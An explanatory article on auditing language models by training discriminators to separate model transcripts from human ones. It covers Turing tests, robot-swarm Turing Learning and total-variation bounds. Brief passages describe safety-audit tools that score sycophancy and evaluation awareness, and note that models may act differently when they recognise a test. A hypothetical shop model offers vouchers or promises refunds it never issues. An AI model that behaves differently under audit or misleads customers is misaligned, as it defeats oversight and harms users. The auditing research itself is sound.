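# Auditing language models with trained discriminators instead of metrics, and what Turing tests show about fooled judges

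## What is a metric-free behavioural audit?

A behavioural audit of a language model (an AI system that writes text, such as the one behind a chatbot) examines what the model does in conversations and tasks, not how it works internally. The auditor draws conclusions from transcripts, the written records of single conversations or tasks. Most auditors score the transcripts for behaviours they listed in advance. In a metric-free audit, the auditor has no such list and instead trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the model's transcripts from reference transcripts, which usually come from people. The better the discriminator tells them apart, the more the model's behaviour differs from the reference.

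The phrase "metric-free" comes from robotics. Li, Gauci and Groß (2016), in *Turing learning*, used it for a method of working out the rules that robots in a swarm follow. The phrase is slightly misleading, since a classifier's accuracy is a number too, and Li and colleagues themselves describe their classifiers as metrics that the process produces along the way. The method avoids only a predefined metric, which is a score for a named behaviour, fixed before anyone has seen the data.

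### Audits with named behaviours

Suppose a shop wants a language model to answer its customer-service chat, and has kept a few thousand chats handled by its trained staff. An ordinary audit would begin with a list of questions, such as whether the model checks the customer's identity, stays polite and gives the right deadline for returns. For each question, the auditor writes a metric, such as a count or a rate, or a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for giving a score. A person or another model then applies these to the transcripts.

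Companies already work this way. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) uses call records from the firm Dialpad, in which a quality check consists of one to ten yes/no questions per conversation. A separate check of procedure has two to twenty, such as whether the agent verified the caller's identity. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, used a language model to score chats for empathy, information seeking, solution provision and proactivity. Scoring with a rubric still requires judgement. When the log of one Alibaba chat lacked the agent's last reply, the model gave the agent 0 for proactivity, while the human annotator allowed for the missing reply and gave 1.

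Safety audits of language models have the same structure on a larger scale. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to play the user and stage a situation, a second to respond, and a third, the judge, to score the result. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The version in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has more than 170 starting scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy (currying favour with the user) and awareness of being under evaluation. The judge gives each dimension a score from 1 to 10 and a written justification. According to Anthropic, a narrower companion tool, Bloom, takes a single behaviour, generates many scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

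Results of this kind are easy to act on because each one is tied to a named behaviour, but behaviours that aren't on the list go uncounted. Suppose the shop's model tends to offer a voucher to customers who are entitled to a refund. It checks identities, stays polite and knows the deadlines. If no item on the list mentions vouchers, the model passes the audit with no faults recorded.

Auditors know about this gap, and Petri has catch-all scores that cover part of it. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing techniques, ranks Petri transcripts on two of them, one for "unprompted bizarre behavior" and one for anything "concerning". But the judge model scores one transcript at a time, by its own sense of what is bizarre, and offering a voucher isn't bizarre. The shop should worry that the model offers one in, say, 30% of refund chats while its staff do so in 5%, but that difference only shows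 up when the two sets of chats are compared. Li and colleagues mention a real example from biology. Herbert-Read and colleagues found in 2015 that people could tell the movements of real fish shoals from simulated ones, even though the simulation matched the real data on the predefined metrics.

### The same audit with a discriminator

To audit the model without a list, the shop first collects reference transcripts, say 2,000 chats by trained staff. It then has the model handle the same 2,000 requests. If the requests differed, the discriminator could tell the transcripts apart just because the staff had dealt with more late parcels.

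Holding the requests constant is hard because a customer's third message depends on the agent's second. The auditor can cut each staff chat at some point and let the model write the next reply, or can have people or another model play the customer. Simulated customers are cooperative and much alike by default, as *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) explains, so a discriminator that sees the whole chat might separate the two sets of chats by the customers' lines alone. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which has language models judge which of two conversations has a human respondent, guards against a similar problem by instructing them to ignore everything the questioner wrote.

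Next, the auditor sets aside part of each collection, perhaps 400 chats, and trains the discriminator on the rest with the labels attached. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) describe a typical procedure for social media replies in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They took equal numbers of human and model-written messages, trained a classifier built on BERT (a small, older language model), tested it on messages kept out of training, and averaged the accuracy over three runs with different random seeds.

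Only the held-out transcripts count, because a classifier can memorise the ones it trained on. Suppose the shop's discriminator correctly labels 340 of the 400 held-out staff chats (85%) and 300 of the 400 held-out model chats (75%). Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 80%, whereas guessing would give 50%. This figure has an exact mathematical meaning, but roughly, a higher accuracy means the two sets of chats differ more.

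The last step is to inspect which features the discriminator used, because the shop cannot tell from an accuracy of 80% what the difference is. Pagan and colleagues trained an additional classifier on readable features and ranked them by importance. Toxicity scores, word counts and average word length ranked high, as did the number of hashtags on Twitter. For the shop, the top feature might be vouchers, or it might be the model's flawless punctuation. Punctuation would be a shortcut, which is a feature that separates the two sets but has nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. The auditor can strip out the punctuation and train the discriminator again.

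Before seeing any data, the auditor still has to decide which requests to use, whose transcripts serve as the reference and what a transcript contains. The contents matter because, as Li and colleagues point out, a classifier cannot learn any characteristic that leaves no trace in the data it receives. If the shop's transcripts include the chat but not the payment records, a model that promises refunds and never issues them may look exactly like staff who issue the refunds they promise.

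### What "adversarial" adds

The audit becomes adversarial when a second system tries to fool the discriminator, which must then improve. Li and colleagues made two populations of programs compete. They rewarded classifiers for telling genuine robot behaviour from counterfeit, and models for passing as genuine. Generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 and used to produce realistic images, are based on essentially the same idea.

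In the shop, the second system could be a program that rewrites the customer-service model's instructions. Say the first discriminator reaches 95% accuracy because the staff make typing errors and the model makes none. The program adds an instruction to make a few. Accuracy falls, and the auditor retrains the discriminator on the new chats. It now has to rely on some other difference, perhaps the length of the replies and, after another round, the vouchers. Each round removes the difference that was easiest to detect. The rewritten model is no longer the one the shop means to deploy, so the auditor still has to test the original.

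Retraining the discriminator is essential to this kind of audit. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* kept its discriminator fixed while an evolutionary search improved the programs that write personas for simulated customers. The search favoured programs if the discriminator gave their customers a high probability of being human. On retail tasks, the average probability rose from 0.11 to 0.78, compared with 0.95 for real people. The discriminator used 19 chosen features, such as words per turn, and the paper warns that a generator could exploit the blind spots of such a classifier with unnatural behaviour. To limit this, the search also rewarded personas that stayed within the range of real customers and covered it well. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), a study of text generators, took a different precaution by reporting results from an extra discriminator that no generator had used in training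 or in producing text.

### Turing's imitation game

Alan Turing came up with the idea of testing a machine by whether a judge can tell it from a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and type their answers, and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Turing guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

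In the three-party form of the Turing test, which has become standard, the judge talks to two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and picks the human. In the two-party form, the judge questions a single witness and decides whether it is a person. Turing mentioned the two-party form only in passing and likened it to an oral examination. According to the Turing test entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), he returned to this form in a 1952 radio discussion and saw the weakness that jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled.

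Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that the three-party form should be harder for the machine because the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is human.

In the audit, the discriminator is the judge, and the staff transcripts take the place of the human witness. Labelling one chat at a time corresponds to the two-party form. Picking out the staff chat from a pair of one staff chat and one model chat corresponds to the three-party form, and the score is the pairwise accuracy. Balanced accuracy doesn't reward a discriminator for answering "model" every time, like Turing's nervous juror. Such a discriminator gets all the model chats right and all the staff chats wrong, so it averages 50%.

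The shop's audit differs from Turing's test in two ways. Turing's interrogator chooses the questions and can follow up a suspicious answer, whereas the shop's discriminator reads finished chats. But the discriminator learns from examples of both human and model chats, while a human judge relies on their own idea of how people write. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019), which proposed evaluating text generators by the error rate of the best possible discriminator, shows why the model's examples matter. It points out that a judge who knows only which replies are acceptable is no better at detecting a model that always gives the same acceptable reply than at detecting a perfect model. If the shop's model sent the same gracious apology to all 2,000 customers, each chat would look fine to such a judge, but a discriminator trained on both human and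 model chats should catch the repetition almost at once.

### When the judge finds no difference

A machine can do well in a Turing test just because the judge is bad at telling machines from people. The audit has the same problem. If the shop's discriminator scores 51%, the model may really behave like the staff, or the discriminator may have been too small or had too few chats to learn from.

Training a discriminator can greatly improve its accuracy. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,146 conversations between real shoppers and a shopping assistant, and 3,549 more in which language models played the shopper. A language model given only a prompt told the real from the simulated with 57% accuracy, and after training on the full set it reached 99%. An auditor who used only the untrained judge might well have concluded that the simulated shoppers were close to real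 ones. A high score also needs careful interpretation, because a simple classifier in the same study reached 92% using only single words and word pairs, so much of the difference lay in vocabulary.

Expertise in the reference behaviour may not help much either. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts read transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, and marked those they thought came from an AI. They marked 57% and 60% of the transcripts from the two models and 51% of those from human therapists, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Judges who disagree that much are probably not detecting anything reliably, so the result is weak evidence that the models matched the therapists.

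Jones and Bergen raise the same difficulty about their own experiment, since judges who guess at random will pick the machine half the time. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could recognise at least one machine. The equivalent in an audit is a positive control, which is a known difference introduced deliberately. The shop could instruct a copy of its model to offer vouchers in half of all refund chats and see whether the discriminator detects the change. If it does not, a score of 51% on the real model is very weak evidence that there is no difference to find.

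### Has anyone run one?

A short literature search found no study that runs the whole audit, including the adversary, on a language model doing its own job, though one may exist. For now, the case for or against the method has to rest on studies that each tested part of it.

The work of Meshi and colleagues comes closest to a full audit. They trained a discriminator because predefined measures might miss ways a conversation can feel unnatural, then tested it on held-out conversations and examined what it had learned. However, they studied simulated customers rather than the assistant, and they used no second system to fool the discriminator. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* includes such a system, also for simulated customers, but leaves out the retraining. Pagan and colleagues train, test and inspect a discriminator for single replies on social media.

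Auditors also use this kind of judge to test whether an audit looks real, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) paired Petri transcripts with transcripts from real use and had a language model pick out the real one. The judge mistook the Petri transcript for the real one in 4.6% of pairs, and in 32.8% once the auditing model could draw on real system prompts, tools and code. These rates measure how real the audit looks to a model, not how the audited model behaves.

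In the three studies of simulated people, the models were imitating humans, so they failed if a discriminator could tell them from humans. But the shop's model is meant to serve customers, and it could differ from the staff in ways that are harmless or even welcome.

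## How did classifiers without a metric do in their first test, on robot swarms?

In the first tests of this kind of classifier, every difference from the reference was a fault, because Li and colleagues wanted exact copies of a robot's behaviour. They had programmed the robots themselves, so they could check how exact the copies were. They first tried their method, later named Turing Learning, on one simulated animal in 2013. *Coevolutionary learning of swarm behaviors without metrics* (Li, Gauci and Gross, 2014) applied it to simulated swarms, and the 2016 paper added physical robots and a proof that a common metric fails at the same task.

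### Two competing populations

The robots were e-pucks, two-wheeled discs about 7 cm across. A sensor at the front detects whether another robot is straight ahead. The rule controlling each robot consists of four numbers: the left and right wheel speeds when nothing is ahead, and the left and right wheel speeds when a robot is. Speeds run from −1 (full speed backwards) to 1 (full speed forwards). With nothing ahead, the wheels turn at −0.7 and −1.0, so the robot reverses in a circle. With a robot ahead, they turn at 1.0 and −1.0, so it spins on the spot. Robots following this rule gather into a single cluster, even though they never drive forwards.

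In each simulated trial, ten robots followed the true rule and an eleventh, the replica, followed a candidate rule with four numbers of its own. The classifier had to decide from a robot's movements whether the robot was genuine or the replica. It was a tiny recurrent neural network with 46 adjustable parameters, which read a sequence one step at a time and kept a memory of earlier steps. Its only inputs were the robot's linear speed and angular speed (how fast it turns), measured ten times a second for ten seconds.

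A population of 100 candidate rules competed with a population of 100 classifiers, under these rewards:

Reward of a candidate = number of classifiers that label its movements genuine ÷ number of classifiers

Reward of a classifier = ½ × (share of genuine recordings it labels genuine + share of counterfeit recordings it labels counterfeit)

The second formula is balanced accuracy. In every generation, an evolutionary algorithm kept the best 50 of each population and produced 50 more by mixing and randomly altering their numbers. Li and colleagues ran this for 1,000 generations and repeated it 30 times. The algorithm never measured how far a replica's speed was from a real robot's.

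### How close were the copies?

The best candidates were very close. Averaged over the 30 runs, they were off by 0.01 on both wheel speeds with nothing ahead, and by 0.07 and 0.06 with a robot ahead. In a second task, the robots push scattered objects together using a rule with six numbers, and the errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.08.

Small errors in a rule can still change what a large swarm does, so Li and colleagues also had 50 simulated robots follow each of the 30 learned rules. All 30 swarms gathered, and none packed significantly more or less tightly than the original. On the object task, 26 of the 30 learned rules did not differ significantly from the original by the same test.

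To check whether the gathering rule just happened to be easy to learn, the researchers drew 1,000 rules at random and ran the method once on each. The average error was below 0.05 for over 89% of the rules and above 0.1 for only 43.

The physical test used eight genuine robots and two replicas in an arena of about 2 by 2.25 metres, filmed from overhead. Each run lasted 100 generations and took five hours, excluding time spent changing batteries and freeing stuck robots. Over ten runs, the average errors were between 0.01 and 0.08. Li and colleagues then loaded the median learned rule onto 40 e-pucks, which gathered in much the same way as 40 e-pucks running the original rule.

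This is strong evidence, but from a small problem. The candidates had the same form as the true rule, so the search only had to find four numbers. When Li and colleagues replaced the candidates with small neural networks of 7, 23 or 47 weights, the method still recovered the rule reasonably well, though the larger networks did worse. They also needed the true rule to measure these errors, and the auditor of a language model has reference transcripts but no true rule.

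### Why squared error learns the average

System identification usually means picking the candidate whose outputs are closest to the real ones. Li and colleagues tried this with the same evolutionary algorithm and a standard metric, squared error. The program squared the difference between the replica's speed and a real robot's speed at each moment, then added up the squares. The algorithm learned the wrong rule, and Li and colleagues explain why in their Theorem 1.

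Suppose a robot has nothing ahead with probability p. A real robot's left wheel then runs at speed y₁, and otherwise at y₂. The replica's left wheel runs at x₁ or x₂ with the same probabilities. The two robots are in different places, so whether one has something ahead is (the theorem assumes) independent of whether the other does. That gives four combinations, and the expected squared difference is

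D = p²(x₁ − y₁)² + p(1 − p)(x₁ − y₂)² + p(1 − p)(x₂ − y₁)² + (1 − p)²(x₂ − y₂)²

To find the x₁ that makes D smallest, set the derivative with respect to x₁ to zero:

2p²(x₁ − y₁) + 2p(1 − p)(x₁ − y₂) = 0, and therefore x₁ = p·y₁ + (1 − p)·y₂

This is the real wheel's average speed, and the same calculation gives the same value for x₂. The candidate with the best score therefore outputs the average whatever its sensor reads.

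In the simulations, robots had nothing ahead 91.2% of the time. The theorem predicts a left wheel speed of 0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0, or about −0.55, whether or not something is ahead. The algorithm learned about −0.54 in both cases. It got the right wheel's speed correct only because that wheel runs at −1.0 in both.

| Wheel and situation | True speed | Average error of Turing Learning, simulated | Average error of Turing Learning, physical | Speed learned with squared error |
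|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, nothing ahead | −0.7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | about −0.54 |
| Right, nothing ahead | −1.0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −1.0 |
| Left, robot ahead | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.05 | about −0.54 |
| Right, robot ahead | −1.0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | about −1.0 |

The squared-error metric gives a perfect copy of the robot about twice the expected error of a replica that never reacts to anything. For independent X and Y, the expected squared difference equals the variance of X, plus the variance of Y, plus the square of the difference between their averages. A replica with the true rule has the same average as the real robot but adds its own variance, so its expected error on the left wheel is about 0.46. A replica that always outputs the average adds no variance, so its expected error is about 0.23.

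The same thing could happen with text. Suppose half of the shop staff's replies are 10 words long and half are 50, in no predictable order. If the auditor scores the model by the squared difference in length between its reply and the staff reply to the same message, the model scores best by always writing 30 words, a length the staff never use.

### How much does the proof rule out?

The theorem rules out only squared error between recordings that do not line up in time. An engineer could still compare how often each speed occurs. The real left wheel runs at −0.7 about 91% of the time and at 1.0 the rest, so a wheel stuck at −0.55 would fail that comparison. Most metrics in an ordinary behavioural audit are closer to this kind. If the staff offer vouchers in 5% of refund chats, a model that also offers them in 5% gets a perfect score on the voucher rate, and the theorem gives no reason to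 distrust that score.

The simulated fish provide a better argument against relying on predefined metrics. In *A Turing test for collective motion*, Herbert-Read, Romenskyy and Sumpter (2015) filmed schools of 10 to 60 Pacific blue-eyes and built a simulation that matched them on two statistics, how well the fish align with one another and how far each is from its nearest neighbour. They then showed people pairs of videos of ten moving dots, one showing the movements of real fish and the other those of simulated fish. Eighteen researchers who study collective motion could pick out the real fish at the first attempt.

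Of the 1,775 members of the public who played the game online, far more than chance would predict got either all six of their pairs right or all six wrong. Someone who gets all six wrong has noticed the difference as surely as someone who gets all six right, but has the labels the wrong way round. Webster and Amos (2020), in *A Turing test for crowds*, found much the same with human crowds. Untrained people could reliably see a difference between real and simulated crowds shown side by side but could not say which was real, because they had an idealised picture of how crowds move. A trained discriminator avoids this problem because its training examples are labelled.

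Players with a perfect score mentioned how smooth the paths were and how the group was spaced. Both can be measured, so the next list of metrics could include the difference that the first list missed.

The classifiers learned "without being told what to look for", in the words of Robohub's popular account, *Machines can learn by simply observing* (2016), but only within the data the researchers chose to supply. Li and colleagues decided that a classifier would receive two speeds for ten seconds and have 46 parameters to process them. When the researchers made the sensor's field of view a fifth unknown, they had to lengthen the recordings to 100 seconds.

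Withholding information from the classifier can also be the right decision. In the physical test, the genuine robots had blue markers on top and the replicas had orange and purple ones, so that the camera could tell them apart. A classifier with access to the video could have reached 100% accuracy on colour alone, which would have given the candidates no information about movement. Groß, Gu and colleagues warn in *Generalizing GANs* (2017) that if the tracking equipment treats the two groups differently, the discriminator may pick up on that difference and make it impossible to infer the behaviour.

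### The top-ranked classifiers were mediocre judges

Li and colleagues treated the learned rule as the main product and the classifiers as a by-product, which they suggested could detect faulty robots in a swarm. An auditor starts with an existing model and needs a discriminator, so the quality of the classifiers is more relevant to an audit than how accurately the learned rule copied the robots.

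In each generation, Li and colleagues tested the classifier that the contest ranked highest. It had to label the real robots genuine and the replicas counterfeit. The replicas used a grid of 14,641 rules spanning the possible rules, with 11 values for each of the four numbers. The classifier watched each robot in ten trials, and a robot counted as judged counterfeit only if the classifier labelled it counterfeit in all ten. The top classifier's balanced accuracy rose for the first five generations, fell, and then fluctuated between 62% and 80%.

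The decline happens because the candidates quickly converge on rules close to the true one, leaving later classifiers with almost no other kind of candidate to judge. A classifier that specialises in detecting those few near-copies scores highest, even if it would accept a robot that behaves quite differently. In the physical runs, the top-ranked classifiers did not decline in this way. Li and colleagues suggest that noise may have kept them from specialising within the 100 generations.

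The simulated populations did contain good general judges. In each generation, the best classifier on the grid did better than the one the contest ranked highest, and by the end the best one was more than 95% accurate. But the contest's rankings did not identify it, so the researchers had to find it by running another 146,410 trials in which they already knew the right answers.

In *Automated Reverse Engineering of Agent Behaviors*, the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, Li (2016) first ranked the classifiers on recordings from every past generation, but accuracy still dropped to around 65%. He then used the ten top-ranked classifiers as a panel and called a robot counterfeit if any one of them did. The panel was more than 95% accurate after 1,000 generations, and selecting it required no known answers. Presumably its members had specialised in different opponents and together covered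 most of the grid. Panels of 10 to 25 worked well, but accuracy fell sharply at 75, probably because at least one member was usually wrong about a genuine robot.

If the shop runs an adversarial audit, a panel of several good discriminators would therefore be safer than the last round's discriminator alone. That one has learned to catch the latest rewritten version of the model, and may do worse on the original. The shop would still need a positive control to check whether its panel works, just as Li needed the grid to discover that ten members were enough and 75 too many.

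### Rare situations take longer to learn

For the gathering rule, the candidates' wheel speeds for an empty view were close to the true values after about 50 generations, while the speeds for a robot ahead took about 200. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency, since a robot has another one ahead only 8.8% of the time, or in about nine of the 100 readings in a recording. The object task fits this explanation. The speeds for its rarest situation, which occurs 12.6% of the time, took about 400 generations, while those for the two more common ones were settling after about 200. Among the 1,000 random rules, the errors were also significantly larger for the wheel speeds with a robot ahead.

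These few data points from one type of robot do not establish a general rate, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect the same problem elsewhere. A classifier gains little from learning to spot an error that most recordings do not contain, and the candidates gain nothing from correcting that error until some classifier spots it. If 1% of the shop's 2,000 chats involve a bereaved customer, the discriminator has about 20 examples of how the staff handle such chats, minus those the auditor has set aside for testing.

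### Classifiers that choose the stimulus

When a situation is rare, researchers can collect more data or let the classifier create the situation, as Turing's interrogator does by choosing the questions. In *A Coevolutionary Approach to Learn Animal Behavior Through Controlled Interaction* (2013), Li, Gauci and Groß gave each classifier a second output that set the brightness of the light around a simulated animal.

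The animal moved along a line. In medium light, its speed depended directly on the brightness. In very dim or very bright light, its speed could fade at one of three rates, depending on how many times the light had jumped between the two extremes without a medium phase. The task was to learn four numbers, one for medium light and three for the rates of fading. Random light almost never reveals the last of them. In the version in Li's thesis, revealing it takes at least nine steps of dim and bright light in the right order. Each step has a one in ten chance of coming up at random, so any particular sequence of nine has a one in a billion chance.

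Li and colleagues ran the contest 100 times with classifiers that controlled the light and 100 times with each of two kinds of random light. The classifiers that controlled the light learned to switch it between dim and bright, and the candidates learned all four numbers. With random light, the candidates learned only the first two.

Classifier accuracy can be as low as 51% even when the copies are badly wrong, as the results for the passive classifiers show. These classifiers improved slightly at first, as they learned to use the two numbers they could observe. The candidates then got those two right, and the classifiers fell back to 50%, the same accuracy that perfect copies would produce. But the other two numbers were drifting because no classifier penalised them, and by the last generation the median total squared error was approaching ten billion.

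The thesis also compares these results with those of squared error, which does rather well here. With random light and the same number of experiments on the animal, squared error got the first two numbers exactly right and the third right to within 1.2%, but was off by about half on the fourth. Turing Learning with random light was off by 14% on the second number and by tens of thousands of per cent or more on the last two. Li then combined squared error with a search for the light sequences that exposed the largest disagreement between candidate and animal. The combination got all four numbers right to within about 0.001%, whereas the largest error of Turing Learning with control of the light was 0.15%. Squared error works in this case because the animal always reacts to the same light in the same way, so the two recordings line up.

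Squared error stopped working once the agent's behaviour involved chance. Li's next agent had two states, still and moving. In bright light it had a 10% chance per step of starting to move, and it stopped again at the next step unless the light went dim. The same light could therefore produce different behaviour each time, and minimising squared error produced a model that starts at once, never stops and moves at almost zero speed, which is probably close to the real agent's average. Turing Learning recovered the speed and both probabilities with errors of 0.03 or less, whether or not the classifiers controlled the light. When the agent had a third state, it reached that state so rarely that Turing Learning recovered its speed there accurately only if the classifiers controlled the light.

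Groß and colleagues extended this to four states. A trial of 100 steps allows 2¹⁰⁰ light sequences, and no fixed sequence works, because the discriminator has to change the light when the agent happens to move up a state. The discriminators learned to wait for a change in speed and then switch the light to hold the agent in that state. In 20 runs of each version, only the version in which the discriminator controlled the light recovered all five unknown numbers accurately.

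In their second experiment, a simulated e-puck robot had to work out the positions of its own eight proximity sensors. The discriminator drove the robot around an arena with nine movable obstacles, received the sensor readings, and classified the sensor layout as the real one or a candidate. A typical discriminator turned the robot until an obstacle had passed in front of one sensor after another, then drove forward and pushed the obstacle. Only the version that controlled the wheels recovered the sensors' directions accurately, and no version accurately recovered their distances from the robot's centre.

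Groß and colleagues then measured how much of the discriminators' success came from reacting to what they observed. In 2,000 trials where they controlled the robot's wheels, the best discriminators were right 69.45% of the time. In another 2,000, the robot replayed the movements from the first set regardless of what the discriminator did, and accuracy fell to 58.60%. The replayed movements had been useful tests in the original trials, but they no longer matched the robot's starting position or the positions of the obstacles.

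An audit of finished chats, like the passive classifiers, can only observe. Suppose the shop's model offers a voucher only after a customer has refused an apology twice. The 2,000 stored requests may contain hardly any such customers, and a script that refuses at two fixed points may not match when the model apologises. A discriminator that writes the customer's next message can wait for the apology and then refuse it.

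## What does a discriminator's accuracy measure?

As the light experiments showed, an accuracy near 50% is poor evidence that two sources behave alike. The accuracy of the best possible discriminator, however, gives the total variation distance between the sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A real discriminator's accuracy gives only a lower bound on this distance.

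### The best possible discriminator

Suppose the shop's staff produce a particular transcript x with probability p(x), and the model produces it with probability q(x). The auditor tosses a coin to decide which of the two to draw a transcript from. By Bayes' rule, the probability that transcript x came from the staff is

½p(x) ÷ [½p(x) + ½q(x)] = p(x) ÷ [p(x) + q(x)]

The best possible discriminator outputs this number and labels x "staff" if the number is above ½, which happens when p(x) is larger than q(x). Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for generative adversarial networks in 2014, and *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* derives it for text.

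As an example, suppose refund chats can end in only three ways and differ in nothing else.

| How the chat ends | Staff, p | Model, q | p ÷ (p + q) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 70% | 50% | 0.58 | staff |
| Voucher | 5% | 30% | 0.14 | model |
| Apology only | 25% | 20% | 0.56 | staff |

The best discriminator labels voucher chats "model" and all others "staff". It classifies 95% of the staff chats and 30% of the model chats correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%.

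The general formula takes one more step. Let A be the set of transcripts for which a discriminator answers "model". Write P(A) for the share of staff transcripts that fall in A, and Q(A) for the share of model transcripts that do. Then

balanced accuracy = ½[1 − P(A)] + ½Q(A) = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)]

The best discriminator picks the set A that makes Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible. That largest difference is the total variation distance, or TV, so

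best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½TV

TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they have no transcript in common. In the table it is 0.25, the gap between the two voucher rates. If the best discriminator reached 80% accuracy, TV would be 0.6.

### Why no metric can show a larger difference

A yes/no metric also picks out a set of transcripts, such as those that mention a voucher, so by the definition of TV, its rates for staff and model can't differ by more than TV. The same limit holds for a graded metric that gives each transcript a score f(x) between 0 and 1. The difference between the model's average score and the staff's is the sum of f(x)[q(x) − p(x)] over all transcripts. The sum is largest, and equals TV, when f(x) is 1 wherever q is larger than p and 0 everywhere else.

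If the shop scores a refund as 1, a voucher as 0.5 and an apology as 0, the staff average 0.725 and the model averages 0.65. The gap of 0.075 is well below the limit of 0.25. On a 1-to-10 scale like Petri's, the limit is nine times TV, because the highest and lowest scores are nine points apart.

If the best possible discriminator scored 50%, TV would be 0 and every metric of this kind would have the same average for both sources, so the auditor would not need the list of metrics. At 52%, no behaviour could differ in frequency between the sources by more than 4 percentage points. This bound is probably the best theoretical argument for a metric-free audit, because it covers behaviours that nobody has thought of.

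The argument doesn't cover quantities without an upper limit, such as money. If the model wrongly pays out £1 million in one chat in 10,000, TV may be only 0.0001, but the average cost per chat rises by £100. The argument also applies only to the requests in the audit. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) define a stricter kind of imitation, in which the distance must stay small for every possible mix of contexts. They point out that there is no good way to test this, because the number of contexts can be infinite. In their test, a language model acts as judge and chooses the questions, and they measure how far its success rate exceeds ½.

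A large TV also doesn't imply a large difference on any given metric. A discriminator could reach 99% accuracy from punctuation alone, even if staff and the model offered vouchers equally often.

### A real discriminator gives a lower bound

Every discriminator that gives definite answers corresponds to some set A, and Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed TV. So if a discriminator's balanced accuracy on held-out transcripts is a, TV is at least 2a − 1, up to sampling error. The shop's 80% implies a TV of at least 0.6. In the study of simulated shoppers, the prompted language model's 57% implies a TV of at least about 0.14, and the trained model's 99% implies at least about 0.98. Both bounds are correct, but the first is nearly useless. A real discriminator's accuracy, however low, never gives an upper bound on TV.

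The information a discriminator receives can limit its accuracy. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation* explains that any set of features can expose a poor model but cannot certify a good one, since the model's text may differ from human text in ways the features don't capture. Adding features can only raise the best achievable accuracy, and removing them, as the shop does when it strips out punctuation, can only lower it.

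A discriminator's accuracy also depends on the size of its network. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied the largest difference in average output that any network of a given size can produce between two sources. This "neural net distance" can be close to zero even when the sources are very different. They proved that a network of limited size can't distinguish a source from a large enough fixed sample of its own output. In the shop's case, a model that only replayed saved staff chats would fool such a network if it had enough of them. More training examples would not help, because the limit comes from the network's size.

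For the theorem to apply, the number of chats in the store must exceed the number of adjustable parameters divided by the square of the distance one is willing to miss, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a network with 100 million parameters and a distance of 0.1, that is ten billion chats. The theorem does not establish whether such a network would catch a smaller store. It raises a serious concern about classifiers with 46 parameters, but gives little reason to think that a large discriminator would miss a model with a few thousand stock replies.

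Larger networks have the opposite problem, since they can find differences that exist only in the training data. Arora and colleagues show that a finite sample can look very far from its own source by the standard measures when the discriminator has no limits. According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), the set of available discriminators must be rich enough to separate any two different sources, yet small enough for the result on a sample to hold for new data.

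Even if a network could represent a good discriminator, training may not find it. *GRASP* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2023) offers a partial check. Its test uses held-out labelled examples to check whether a classifier's outputs are further from the true probabilities, on average, than a chosen tolerance. It limits the rate of false alarms for any number of examples. If the shop's discriminator fails, its outputs are not close to p ÷ (p + q), but its answers could still be the best possible, since an output of 0.9 leads to the same answer as the true probability of 0.6. If it passes, the test may have had too few examples to detect an error.

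### Estimating the two probabilities directly

The best discriminator needs only two numbers for each transcript, p(x) and q(x). *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation* uses this fact to build a measure called HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation). The language model gives q(x), the probability that it would write a given sentence. To approximate p(x), the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to rate how typical the sentence was from 1 to 5. For sentences from Reddit, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with how often the sentence occurred.

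Each sentence becomes a point with two coordinates, the average rating and the model's log probability per word. A classifier labels each point based on its 16 nearest neighbours, and HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it separates the sources perfectly. With the best possible discriminator, the score would be 1 − TV.

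Human ratings can miss a lack of variety, as the results for a model that writes news headlines show. At the standard setting, a classifier that used only the ratings was right 71% of the time. When the researchers lowered the model's temperature, which makes it favour its most likely words, that accuracy fell to 54%, so the headlines seemed almost human by the ratings alone. But the accuracy of a classifier that used both coordinates rose from 73.5% to 87%, because the model now wrote good headlines of too few kinds. These figures come from 100 human and 100 model sentences per task, so they could be off by several points, but the two changes are large and in opposite directions.

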